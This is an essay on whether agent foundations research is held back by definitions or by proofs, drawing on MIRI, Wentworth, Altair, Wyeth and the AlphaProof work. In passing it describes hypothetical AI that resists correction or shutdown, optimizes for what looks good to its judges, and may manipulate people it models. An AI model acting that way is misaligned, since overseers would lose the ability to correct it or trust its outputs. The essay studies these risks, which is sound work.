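# Is agent foundations research held back by definitions or by proofs?

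## Agent foundations, deconfusion and a prover that cannot model people

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that looks for mathematical accounts of agency, goals, reasoning and correction. It studies agents in general, including people, robots and programs, rather than particular AI systems. The work is mostly mathematics, with some philosophy. Researchers propose definitions, prove theorems about them and publish problems that they cannot yet state precisely.

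The field takes its name from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), a research agenda that Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers improve its design, since early versions will contain mistakes. They listed six topics under these questions: how an agent can model a world that contains it, how it should decide, how it should reason about mathematical facts it has not yet worked out, how it can trust successors smarter than itself, how its design can tolerate human error, and how it can learn what people value.

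Much of this depends on what an agent is, what it means for an agent to have a goal, and what it means for an agent to accept correction.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the field's open problems, uses two characters to show the difficulty with the notion of an agent. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, interacting only through the screen and controller, and he can hold the entire game in his head. The game is a function from button presses to results, so his best move is the input with the highest score. Emmy, like any real robot, lives inside the world she acts on. Her choice is itself a fact about that world, and she takes only one action, so it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the ones she never takes.

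Goals have at least two candidate definitions, which Lionel Levine compares in *Math for AI safety* (2026). Economists describe a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible course of events, and the agent tries to maximize its expected value. In theoretical neuroscience, a goal can be a probability distribution over the observations the agent would like to receive, and the agent acts to make that distribution come true. For example, an agent whose distribution puts almost all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. If utility is the sum of the logarithms of the goal probabilities, one part of the neuroscientists' formula for choosing actions is expected utility. But their formula has another term that rewards the agent directly for learning about hidden facts, whereas the economists' agent values information only for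 what it can do with it.

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept, and not undermine, correction or shutdown by its operators. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep people from changing that goal. They doubted that penalties for deception would help, because the agent would still gain by resisting changes and would only have to stay outside the technical definition of "deception". The shutdown problem is a toy version of the difficulty. It asks for preferences that lead an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it any reason to cause or prevent the press. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein called a formal version of corrigibility "elusive".

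### Choosing, stating and proving

Soares later called the aim of such research deconfusion, which Soares (2018), *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, defines as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gives the example of infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700, he says, were just as confused. By twenty he was no longer confused in that way, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out, not because he was a better mathematician than the people of 1700. Agent foundations does not yet have comparable concepts. *Deconfusion*, an introductory web page on the subject, describes researchers who have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable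 and have certain provable properties, but who have not yet managed to define them.

To turn an intuition into a theorem, somebody has to choose a definition, state a claim in its terms, and prove the claim. People often do all three at once without noticing that they are separate steps, but the steps are easy to tell apart in a small case, such as the fair division of a cake.

Ann, Bob and Carol want to share a cake fairly. Ann likes icing and Bob likes sponge, so pieces of equal weight may please nobody. A function $v_i$ can represent person $i$'s tastes by giving the fraction of the cake's total value that any piece has for them. The whole cake is worth 1 to everyone, and the values of separate pieces add up. Under one candidate definition, a division among $n$ people is fair if it is proportional, which means that each person's own piece is worth at least $1/n$ to them. Under another,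 it is fair if it is envy-free, which means that nobody values someone else's piece above their own.

When two people divide a whole cake, the proportional and envy-free definitions of fairness agree. If Ann's piece is worth at least half to her, Bob's is worth at most half to her, so she has nothing to envy. With three people, the definitions can disagree. Suppose Ann values her own piece at 1/3, Bob's at 2/3 and Carol's at nothing. Her share is proportional, but she would rather have Bob's. Someone who had only considered two people would not know that they had to choose between the definitions. This is why an adequate definition has to be a formal definition that picks out what people meant by the informal concept, including in cases nobody had thought of.

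Once envy-freeness is the definition, we can state claims such as "any two people can divide any cake without envy." The proof uses the old rule that one person cuts and the other chooses. Ann cuts the cake into two pieces she values equally (which is always possible if value varies smoothly along the cake), and Bob takes the piece he prefers. Ann has no envy because both pieces are worth the same to her, and Bob has none because he chose first.

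The middle job can fail while the other two go well. If somebody states the claim for any number of people but forgets to require that the pieces add up to the whole cake, the claim can be proved in one line by throwing the cake away. Everyone gets nothing, so nobody prefers another person's share to their own. The proof is correct, but it proves a different claim from the one intended.

### What a proof checker guarantees

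A computer would accept that proof as well. A formal statement is a claim in a language precise enough for a computer to check a proof of it, and Lean is a widely used example. A finished Lean proof is a data structure, the proof term, that encodes the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. Lean's kernel, a small core program, reads the term and accepts or rejects it. According to the Lean Language Reference, the system's manual, the kernel has no other task. People rarely write proof terms directly and instead apply tactics, small programs that each carry the proof one step forward.

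An automated prover chooses the tactics itself. A well-documented example is AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, which proved three of the problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes in the current state of the proof, which consists of the available hypotheses and the open goals. It outputs a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how hard the rest of the proof will be. A search program tries the tactics, Lean runs each one and returns the new state, and the search continues from the states that look best. At the end, the kernel checks the result. Thousands of bad guesses by the network waste only computing time, because the kernel does not accept an invalid proof.

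That guarantee covers only the proof. The Lean manual tells users to distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. It then describes increasingly strict checks. The weakest is a check mark in the editor. In a stricter check, the user lists the axioms on which the proof rests, which exposes any gap its author left open. In the strictest, a separate tool replays the proof and compares its conclusion with a statement written in a trusted setting. Even then, the manual includes among the remaining assumptions that nobody made an error in writing the statement. Levine imagines the same failure in a tool for proving inequalities, which returns a correct formal proof of something weaker than its user intended. He classes this as a gap in the definition of what the tool should do, and a better proof search would not close it.

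AlphaProof's training shows that a system can learn to prove statements even when they don't capture what people meant. Training required far more practice problems than people had written in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues used autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics into formal statements and proofs. A language model turned about 1 million problems in ordinary mathematical prose into about 80 million formal ones. The translations did not have to be faithful, because a garbled problem was still a definite claim that AlphaProof could practice proving or disproving. The benchmark tests were meant to check whether AlphaProof could solve the problems people had actually posed, so for those the team used statements that people had formalized by hand.

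### Human models and the human-blind prover

If a machine can become good at proofs without grasping what people meant by the statements, theorem proving is a natural place to try out AI that does not model people at all. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant make the case for such AI in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Their definition of a human model covers any part of an AI system that represents or imitates human preferences, judgement, thought or behaviour, including models learned from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval.

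Their main worry is about checking the machine's work. If a system without a human model produces a design that looks good to its human judges, that is fair evidence that the design is good. A system that models its judges may instead have found what looks good to them. They connect this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy stops tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. They add that a bug or two can bring a system with an accurate model of people uncomfortably close to one that manipulates them. They give theorem proving as one example of a complex task that can be specified without reference to people, but grant that avoiding human models altogether is hard.

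The extreme version of this idea is a human-blind prover, an automated theorem prover built and trained to have no human model. It takes in formal statements and outputs proofs or disproofs, without representing the people who wrote the statements or their reasons for writing them.

Recent strong provers are far from this limit. Before practising on formal problems, AlphaProof trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of code and mathematical text, then on some 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a large Lean library of human-written proofs. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI that learns from human text to be much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated environment. Mathematical text is a narrow sample of humanity, but even a prover trained only on the formal library would inherit human choices, because mathematicians chose which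 definitions to include and which theorems to prove.

The work that comes closest to the limit is small in scale. Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, gave a learning agent three axioms of propositional logic (the logic of "if", "not", "and" and "or") and one rule of inference, which yields Y from X and "X implies Y". The agent had no text, library or practice problems. At each step it could write down an axiom or apply the rule, and whenever its steps ended in a single formula, that formula counted as a theorem and became a goal for later attempts. From time to time the algorithm chose general theorems that the agent could not reliably prove again and added them to the agent's moves as lemmas. The agent found tens of thousands of theorems this way and solved problems from a human-written benchmark that it had never trained on.

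Ota and colleagues show that useful lemmas can come from rules alone, but only in propositional logic, a tiny part of mathematics. Their method adds theorems to its library but never new concepts, and they decided themselves what counts as "useful".

A capable human-blind prover working on the cake problem would do well at one of the three jobs. It would treat $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ as functions with certain properties, and it would not matter that they stand for appetites. It could find the cut-and-choose proof and the case in which a proportional division leaves Ann envious. But given the careless statement, it would also return the empty division, and it would have no grounds for preferring envy-freeness to equal weight as a definition of "fair".

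Soares and Fallenstein had a related concern in 2014, when they limited their agenda to problems that people could not safely hand to machines. They argued that it is risky to hand over a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is. For example, a researcher who has probability theory can ask a machine for ever better approximations to an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Without the theory, the researcher could only ask for good ways to revise confidence in claims, and would find it much harder to say what counts as an answer.

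### Two ways to depend on people

Whether a system that cannot model people could do more than prove things depends on how a definition involves people.

A definition has content dependence when its own terms refer to people, for example to a supervisor's wishes. Corrigibility is the obvious case. The version in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which paraphrases earlier work by Soares and others, includes the condition that the agent must not stop humans from pressing the button. To apply that condition to a real machine, one has to settle who counts as a human and what counts as stopping one.

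Choice dependence is less visible. The definition does not mention people, but it takes human judgement to see that it is the right one. For example, the problem of logical priors asks what probabilities a reasoner should assign to mathematical sentences before it has proved or refuted any of them. An answer would mention sentences, numbers and programs, but not people. Yet Soares and Fallenstein wrote that part of the difficulty was not knowing which properties are desirable in such a prior, or which are possible. Proofs can settle which properties are possible. After one team defined a prior with attractive properties, Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computation can approximate it. Deciding which properties are desirable takes judgement, and it is debatable whether that judgement draws on knowledge of people, or only on knowledge of reasoning that any good enough reasoner could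 come to share.

Many in the field think that finding the right definitions is the hard step in agent foundations. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, says that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones, and that theorems come after the concepts. John Wentworth, another researcher, describes searching for "True Names", formulations that keep working as intended under strong optimization. If they are wrong and proofs are the bottleneck, a powerful prover that cannot model people would speed the field up as soon as somebody built one. If they are right, the prover's usefulness depends on whether it could also find the definitions, or whether that takes knowledge of what people mean and care about.

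## The view that finding the right concepts is the hard step, and its critics

Besides infinity, Soares cites electromagnetism as a historical example in support of the search for concepts. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic effects, guided by an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and, as Soares tells it in MIRI's 2018 update, expressed those pages in three lines of mathematics. Faraday was already getting correct results, but Maxwell's equations let people without Faraday's gifts get them too. Soares thinks this is why the field then grew quickly.

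He thinks that people who study powerful AI still rely on loose intuitions. He suspects that current ideas of "optimization" and "aiming" are too imprecise for anyone to direct a very capable system safely. As evidence, he says that if someone pressed him to explain either word, he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense.

Soares gives the example of Deep Blue. It reasons about a chessboard, so nobody worries that it will take over the world. Some dangers seem to begin only when a system reasons "about the real world", and it would help to know what that phrase means. Ancient people reasoned well without any idea that the universe obeys equations, so it cannot mean that the system's hypotheses literally include reality. Perhaps it means that the system builds small representations of the whole of reality, but then somebody has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full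 of spirits counts as such a representation and a chessboard does not. Soares, who writes that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", has no answer and suspects that these are not even the right questions. A theorem prover could not help him yet, because he has no claim for it to prove.

He also explains that engineering might not produce these concepts on its own, because nobody needs them to build powerful AI. Evolution produced human brains without any model of what it was doing, and those brains pursue goals that only roughly match the spread of genes. People use birth control, for example. Engineers who improve AI systems by trial and error could likewise produce a powerful optimizer whose goals differ from the ones they trained it on.

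Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, went further in 2016. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) reprints the passage. He expected any technique that could go into a safe AI to have a very simple core idea that fills about three paragraphs and looks obvious once written down. A book of difficult theorems might follow. He compares the simple idea of a causal model with the complexity of proving everything that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had to say about such models. But he did not expect the complicated parts to carry over to real AI systems. He thought the main benefit would come from stating problems crisply enough for people to see that they are open, and after that from the simpler properties of a solution, so most of the proofs would be unnecessary as well as easier than finding the idea.

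### From Goodhart's law to True Names

John Wentworth reaches a similar conclusion by another route in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He begins with a plan he calls obviously stupid, in which people label actions or outcomes as good or bad and engineers train an AI to pursue the good ones. People sometimes label bad things as good, so the AI learns to produce whatever looks good to them. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn a goal that agrees with the labels during training but not in new situations.

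Neither fault matters much while the AI is weak, since things that look good to people usually are good. Strong optimization changes this because of Goodhart's law. Wentworth retells the story of a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, then nails like lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight. Both measures had been reasonable signs of a productive factory until the factory started trying to maximize them.

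Wentworth disagrees with the common conclusion that every formal target is an imperfect proxy and will eventually fail. He gives a counterexample from security engineering. Designers who worry that a device leaks its internal signals by radio might ensure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the internal ones, but a clever adversary could still recover information using more complicated statistics. If the designers instead make the mutual information zero, no adversary can learn anything about the internal signals from the radio signal.

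A small case shows the difference. Let the internal signal $X$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the device leak $Y = X^2$. The average $E[X]$ is 0, and so is $E[XY] = E[X^3]$, because $X^3$ is also −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correlation is therefore zero, since $E[XY] - E[X]E[Y] = 0$. But an eavesdropper who picks up $Y = 0$ knows that $X$ is 0, and one who picks up $Y = 1$ knows that it is −1 or 1. The leak raises the best chance of guessing $X$ correctly from one in three to two in three, because the guess is always right when $Y = 0$, which happens a third of the time, and right half the time when $Y = 1$.

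Mutual information measures how much uncertainty the leak removes:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

$H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ before the leak, in bits. For three equally likely values it is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$. $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after the leak. No uncertainty remains when $Y = 0$, and one bit (a choice between two equally likely values) remains when $Y = 1$. Since $Y = 1$ two times in three, the average is about 0.667 bits. The leak therefore reveals 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits, about 58% of the initial uncertainty.

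The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is zero exactly when they are independent, meaning that no value of $Y$ changes the probabilities for $X$. An eavesdropper who sees $Y$ therefore can't guess $X$ any better than before, whatever they compute from it. This proof takes only a sentence or two. The hard part was choosing mutual information as the quantity to keep at zero. Designers who chose correlation instead could have correctly proved that $X$ and $Y$ were uncorrelated, and their device could still have leaked the secret.

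Even so, the guarantee covers only the signals in the formula. If the device's power consumption also varies with $X$, an adversary with a power meter can learn about $X$ without using the radio signal. Somebody has to decide which signals to include in $Y$, because the definition of mutual information does not specify them.

Wentworth's AI counterpart of "no information leaks" is a longer list of concepts. For the problem of bad labels, he would like the True Name of human values, of something that points to them, or of a substitute such as "do what I mean" or corrigibility. Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, denies that corrigibility has a True Name. For goals that go astray in new situations, Wentworth would like True Names for "optimizer" and "goal", so that people could inspect a trained system for an optimizer with an unintended goal. These concepts lead to others, including world models,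 abstraction and counterfactuals.

Wentworth grants that people sometimes succeed without such formulations. The one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length, seemed obviously secure long before anybody could prove it. Competition and reputation also got nail-makers to produce good nails long before economists had a robust theory of markets. But people also got encryption and markets badly wrong many times, because they could not tell which parts of a design mattered. Wentworth worries that a failure in AI would look fine at first.

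His test for a True Name is to show, both mathematically and empirically, that systems which satisfy its conditions also have the other properties people expect of the concept. Mutual information passes the mathematical half because one can prove that an adversary gains nothing. Under this test, finding concepts and proving things about them are less separate than Yudkowsky's remarks suggest, because nobody can know that they have found the right concept until they have proved something about it. The empirical half of the test also matters for the dispute over experiments.

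### Neither mathematics nor science

In *Agent foundations*, Altair describes what the search is like for a researcher. He contrasts his work with science, which looks for a theory to explain observations, and with mathematics, which derives theorems from axioms without requiring them to match anything real. He is trying to understand real-world agents, but almost all his methods are mathematical.

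People often ask him what experiments he plans, and he finds it hard to see how any would help. He can't experiment on powerful agents, because they don't exist and he thinks they would be deadly. He also doesn't think existing AI models display what he wants to understand. He says he has enough information about agents, having lived among them for decades, but lacks an understanding of it. He compares this to having an unproved conjecture when the axioms and definitions already determine whether it is true. He says chemistry was different because everyday observations fit far too many theories of matter.

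His model is the theory of computation. Once people had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to engineer, they could make progress on important questions without checking with reality again. He doesn't think they could have found it from nothing. Archimedes, he says, could hardly have worked out computability theory, because nothing in his life would have pointed him to the idea of a computing machine. People of Charles Babbage's time could have, had they thought it urgent, and without knowing anything about transistors. (Altair also wrote that Alan Turing was after better computers. Commenters objected that Turing was trying to settle a problem in pure mathematics, and Altair accepted that he might be wrong.)

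Vladimir Nesov made a related point in a 2019 comment on Chris_Leong's post *Agent Meta-Foundations and the Rocket Alignment Problem* (2019). He wrote that work in agent foundations looks formal but is not formal work within an established setting. People can doodle in mathematics, as physicists and economists often do. So a page of equations from this field may be an early attempt at choosing a definition, even when it looks like finished theory.

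### The demand for contact with real systems

Critics of this view often agree that theory matters but disagree about what is slowing it down. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) argues that AI safety needs the generality of theory, but that the history of science suggests theory requires a huge base of evidence and constant exchange with practice. It proposes deliberately producing dangerous behaviour in current models, under safe conditions, and measuring it. Examples include deception and "mesaoptimizers", trained systems that have become optimizers with goals of their own. Soares's best example, Maxwell's equations, fits the critics' view at least as well as his own, because Maxwell relied on the hundreds of pages of results that Faraday left from years in the laboratory.

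An anonymous commenter on Altair's post made the case at greatest length. The commenter argued that people remember the elegant mathematics that later turned out to describe the world, such as the geometry behind Einstein's theory of gravity, and forget the far larger amount that never did, so elegance is poor evidence that a definition of agency is the right one. The commenter also asked what Altair's eventual theory would imply about humans, or about existing AI models, which are somewhat agentic and easy to test. If it implies nothing about either, there is little reason to trust it about the first powerful AI. Thinking alone also cannot establish how far the systems people actually build behave like agents. Finally, the commenter doubted the comparison with computation, which may be unusual in having such a neat definition, since many other intuitive ideas have resisted every attempt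 to formalize them.

The commenter aysja replied that a large share of science's basic concepts came out of philosophical and mathematical thinking, and listed Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, information theory and Turing machines. Aysja added that most experiments fail too, so a low success rate does not count against theory in particular. The anonymous critic answered that the theories on this list succeeded only because scientists then tested them, repaired them and discarded their rivals. Both can be right, since aysja was talking about where concepts come from and the critic about how people find out which ones to keep. If the critic is right, a field with plenty of candidate definitions and no way to test them is held back by the lack of tests.

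Altair's reply was milder than his post. By "experiments" he had meant things like training a neural network, not all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world. He intends to work out concrete applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims, but he doesn't have one yet, so there is nothing to check.

Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, whose critics complain that its distinctive predictions concern scales no experiment can reach. He said that agent foundations similarly studies idealized superintelligent systems, and uses real people and AI models mainly as examples to fit its theories to. Altair denied that he or most others in the field work by reasoning about idealized superintelligence, and said he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell asked him for examples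 of such predictions.

Cole Wyeth, a researcher in the field, pointed to his earlier prediction that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at predicting data drawn from the universal distribution. This distribution is a mathematical ideal of prediction that gives a sequence higher probability the shorter the programs that generate it. Models apparently do, though Wyeth called the link to theory very loose. His claim is about real systems, but it concerns how well they predict data, and the universal distribution doesn't cover goals or correction.

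In June 2026, Fernand0 argued in *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a series of posts, that the demand for "more empirical grounding" is meaningless. One of the posts, *Bunk in AF*, claims that the only sensible positions are that a non-empirical theory of agency is possible or that agent foundations is not a field. Fernand0 gives these views to two characters, Alice and Bob, who agree that much of the existing work is bunk and that experiments could make some of it more valuable. Alice thinks that failed attempts are normal in a young field and that the salvageable ones belong elsewhere. Bob thinks that the failures show there was never a field, and that the good parts should become empirical research. Neither thinks that agent foundations itself needs experiments.

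Fernand0 is right that agreement on those premises settles very little. But the argument conflates what a finished theory contains with how people arrive at it. Computability theory contains no experiments, yet by Altair's own account Archimedes could not have found it, because he lacked the right experience. Someone can believe both that a non-empirical theory of agency is possible and that observing today's AI models is the quickest way to learn which concepts it should contain. Wentworth's test is partly empirical, so it is compatible with this position.

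Another post of the same month, *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, describes a stalemate. The field's goal is so distant that progress doesn't make anyone feel closer to it, but nobody has shown that the goal is impossible. People try, fail and give up, and the next person knows no more than they did about whether to try.

### Getting from a theory to a safe design

Even if the field found its definitions and proved its theorems, it would still need a way to apply them to an actual AI system, and some critics think this is the hard part. Rice and Manheim examined this question for what MIRI called highly reliable agent designs, its mathematical work on how an agent should reason and decide. They found that supporters had made several different arguments for the work, often without distinguishing them.

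The most modest case is that the work teaches people something useful about how AI could fail, whether or not it is the most important research to do. The deconfusion case is more ambitious. It is that nobody can hope to make advanced AI safe while so confused about agency, and that becoming less confused would help even without an exact theory. The other two cases require a precise theory. In one, people use the theory to build at least one advanced AI whose reasoning they understand. In the other, they use it to predict the behaviour of any advanced AI, including opaque systems trained by others. Definitions good enough for building one understandable system might be far too weak for predicting every system.

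Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of theory on top of it. Their example is economics, where one might hope to build from individual preferences to markets, and from markets to inflation and recessions. An imprecise theory is more like an analogy, useful locally but too weak to build on. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that MIRI's theories will always be imprecise. Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, suspects that the details of good reasoning are "messy", in which case no precise theory of it exists. Richard Ngo accepts the aim of deconfusion but notes that work on machine learning systems also makes people less confused, so a shortage of concepts is not by itself a reason to do this kind of mathematics.

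Daniel Dewey, then a program officer at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a different objection in 2017. He pointed to AIXI, a formal definition of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, and Dewey found no sign that it had been applicable to real AI systems. He thought that similar work might produce other descriptions that take too much computation to use. If he is right, the field could get both its definitions and its proofs and still not help anyone build a safe AI.

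Soares replied that he expected a basic understanding of, say, counterfactual reasoning to help in a general way with many known kinds of failure, including deception. He did not expect each result to fix a particular fault. This is a reasonable description of how basic science often helps, but it makes the claim hard to check, because no single failure to apply a result counts against it. The following year, he conceded in MIRI's 2018 update that the case for the new research rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations.

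Wentworth, who does aim to predict arbitrary agents, gives a more specific answer to the worry about how much computation this takes. He wants a theory that predicts agents the way statistical mechanics predicts gases. In principle, quantum mechanics already determines how a gas behaves, but nobody can do the calculation particle by particle. Statistical mechanics makes it manageable by replacing the particles with a few quantities such as temperature. A similar theory of agency would reduce the calculation needed. Nobody has produced such a theory, so Dewey's evidence from AIXI stands, but it concerns one very unwieldy ideal and doesn't rule out a better-chosen concept.

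### How confused is everyone?

The *Agent foundations* page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, was last edited in September 2026 and describes the field as dealing with "fundamental confusions about intelligent agents". Wyeth, who works in the field, objects to this wording in *We are confused about agency* (2026). "Confused" suggests that people lack even the concepts to begin discussing agency, and he puts about 65% probability on this being simply wrong. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts, starting with probability, and he thinks that someone who studied them all could explain most of what matters.

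He compares agency to life. Biologists know general principles of life, such as evolution, and physical limits on it, but they also know many mechanisms that no single formula covers. Agency may be intricate in the same way, without being confusing. If so, there may be no single right definition to find. He says researchers would do better to name the specific things that confuse them, such as what it would mean for one system to reliably accept correction from another.

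One commenter replied that the field already has a theory, that agents maximize expected utility, and that the complaint had never been that it lacked one. The commenter argued that the theory's anomalies usually mean a better theory exists, and noted that people before Einstein were confused about space and time even though physicists had many accurate equations that used them. Wyeth answered that he saw no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power, and that most scientific progress outside physics does not replace one elegant theory with another.

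A different commenter used Wyeth's own comparison against him. Biologists before Darwin also had a large literature and many shared terms, but they lacked the concept that explained where species come from. Even in 1900 they knew nothing of the networks through which genes regulate one another. Experts cannot easily tell that their field is missing an idea, because they would need the idea to see the gap. This is a fair warning, but anyone could raise it about any field at any time, so it can't show that the study of agency in particular still lacks a concept as important as Darwin's.

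The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Later in the same discussion, Wyeth, one of the sharpest critics of the phrase, agreed that people lack the concepts needed to align AI, and called this a narrower and more useful claim than confusion about agency. He thinks the concept of agency is in decent shape, and that the missing definitions are for things like correction and communication. He also favoured building one understandable system over understanding all possible ones, because programmers can write programs they can verify but cannot verify arbitrary programs. This is the difference between $\exists$ and $\forall$ in Rice and Manheim's analysis.

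### What would show that definitions are scarce

If agent foundations research is held back by definitions and not by proofs, we would expect problems to usually be solved soon after someone states them exactly. We would also expect researchers to spend most of their time on work that comes before proving anything, and to often solve a stated problem only to find that the statement missed what they cared about. If the field is held back by proofs, we would expect a backlog of exact conjectures that people agree are important and cannot settle.

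Researchers have said a little about how they spend their time. Altair spends his reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. After more than three years he had no theory, and he expected to need perhaps a few more years. He wrote that many theorems get thrown away, and even more of the work that comes before a theorem. He doesn't say how much of his time goes to formulating and how much to proving, but he doesn't describe being stuck on the consequences of a definition he trusts.

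MIRI's hiring experience also supports this view. According to Soares, until about 2018 only a rather unusual kind of mathematician could speed up MIRI's research, and recruits needed research taste extremely close to the organisation's own. If the hard part had been proving stated theorems, a strong mathematician with different taste should have been useful. Soares also says he stumbled on a solution to the original version of one of the 2014 agenda's problems, about how an agent can trust successors like itself, while working mainly on something else. This single anecdote is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if precisely stated problems are the easier kind.

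Wyeth and one of his commenters give different accounts of whether the concepts already exist. Wyeth says that the more he studies, the better he thinks existing work has modelled agency. The commenter had searched several fields for existing models of agency and found little. Neither lists what he looked for and failed to find, so their accounts are hard to compare.

All of this testimony comes from people who chose this kind of work. A deeper weakness is that researchers could spend years without reaching a theory either because the right definition is hard to find or because it doesn't exist, as Christiano and Wyeth suspect for reasoning in general. The time spent doesn't show which explanation is correct. Better evidence would be a definition chosen on conceptual grounds that, without adjustment, correctly predicted how AI systems behave in cases nobody had examined. Altair has said that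 he is aiming for predictions of this kind. A strong prover would allow a second check, since people could give it every problem that the field has managed to state exactly. If it solved them all and researchers still couldn't say what a corrigible agent is, a lack of proofs would not be the obstacle.

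## The view that choosing the concepts takes an understanding of people

One argument that a human-blind prover can't choose definitions is simple. An adequate definition has to match what people meant, which is a fact about people. The prover has no facts about people, so it can't tell which definitions match.

Suppose two towns each want a formal definition of fair division. People in one town have always used "fair" to mean envy-freeness, and people in the other have used it to mean proportionality. If both towns send a prover the same mathematics, including the value functions $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and a list of candidate definitions, it gives them the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them. A more powerful prover would do no better, because its input still wouldn't include what each town means by "fair".

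The prover could avoid this problem if somebody told it something about what people in each town meant, or if one definition turned out to be better for both towns, whatever people there had meant.

### Turning a vague task into an exact one

Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this argument in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They say it would be unclear how to use even a superb theorem prover to make the future better. Systems that model people learn which behaviour is useful from sources such as human preferences. Without such a system, somebody has to convert each useful task into an exact one that doesn't mention people. Explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about, and Kumar and Garrabrant find it hard to see how a machine could do the conversion without modelling humans. If Soares and Wentworth are right, agent foundations is stuck on this conversion.

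They also point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them. A prover that received many conjectures about agents and off switches would have some evidence about what worried the senders, so it is hard to build a prover with no facts about people. This weakens the argument from the two towns, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who wanted a human-blind prover for safety, because a prover that used such hints would be forming a human model that nobody intended.

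Rohin Shah, commenting on their post, thought that avoiding human models would cost a great deal of performance. He pictured the space of all the goals and behaviours an AI could have. Each bit of information about what people want halves that space. A general preference for plans with little impact supplies only a few bits. He argued that the most useful systems will be the ones that gather and correctly interpret the most bits, and that any system with so many bits understands people very well, even if its makers never gave it an explicit model of them. He allowed one possible exception, for tools that work to a formal specification, though he expected a ceiling on their usefulness. (He and Garrabrant returned to the subject in a 2021 conversation.)

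A theorem prover is a tool of this kind, and it might need very little information. Someone who has narrowed the meaning of "agent" to 1,000 candidate definitions needs about ten bits to pick one, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Steering an AI through everything it might do takes vastly more. Shah's argument is therefore strong against a human-blind assistant with broad responsibilities but much weaker against a prover that only has to choose from a list, although someone still has to write the list and supply the ten bits.

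### A few judged examples

People could supply the information needed to choose the concepts by judging examples. Suppose they tell the prover that a person driving to work and a chess program are agents, and that a rock and a wall clock are not. Two features might explain these judgements. Unlike the rock and the clock, the driver and the chess program find another way to reach their goals when something blocks the usual one, and they choose among possible actions by predicting the results.

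| System | People's judgement | Reroutes when blocked | Chooses by predicted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person driving to work | agent | yes | yes |
| Chess program | agent | yes | yes |
| Rock | not an agent | no | no |
| Wall clock | not an agent | no | no |
| Ant colony | ? | yes | no |
| Robot that plans once, then follows its plan blindly | ? | no | yes |

One candidate definition of an agent is a system that reroutes. Another is a system that chooses by predicting results. Both definitions classify all four judged examples the same way, but the ant colony is an agent only under the first, if we assume that it finds new trails around an obstacle without anything in it predicting where each trail leads.

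Two yes-or-no features give four possible kinds of system, and so $2^4 = 16$ ways of sorting them into agents and non-agents. The judged examples cover only two of the four kinds, so four definitions still fit: "reroutes", "predicts", "does both" and "does at least one". Judging more drivers and rocks would not eliminate any of these definitions. Judging the ant colony would eliminate two, and then judging the robot would leave only one.

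A human-blind prover could help find these informative cases, because finding a case where two formal definitions disagree is a mathematical problem. It could describe a system that reroutes but doesn't predict, ask a person whether the system is an agent, discard the definitions that don't fit the answer, and repeat. If exactly one of 1,000 candidate definitions is right, this takes ten questions when every answer halves the list, and 999 when every answer eliminates only one.

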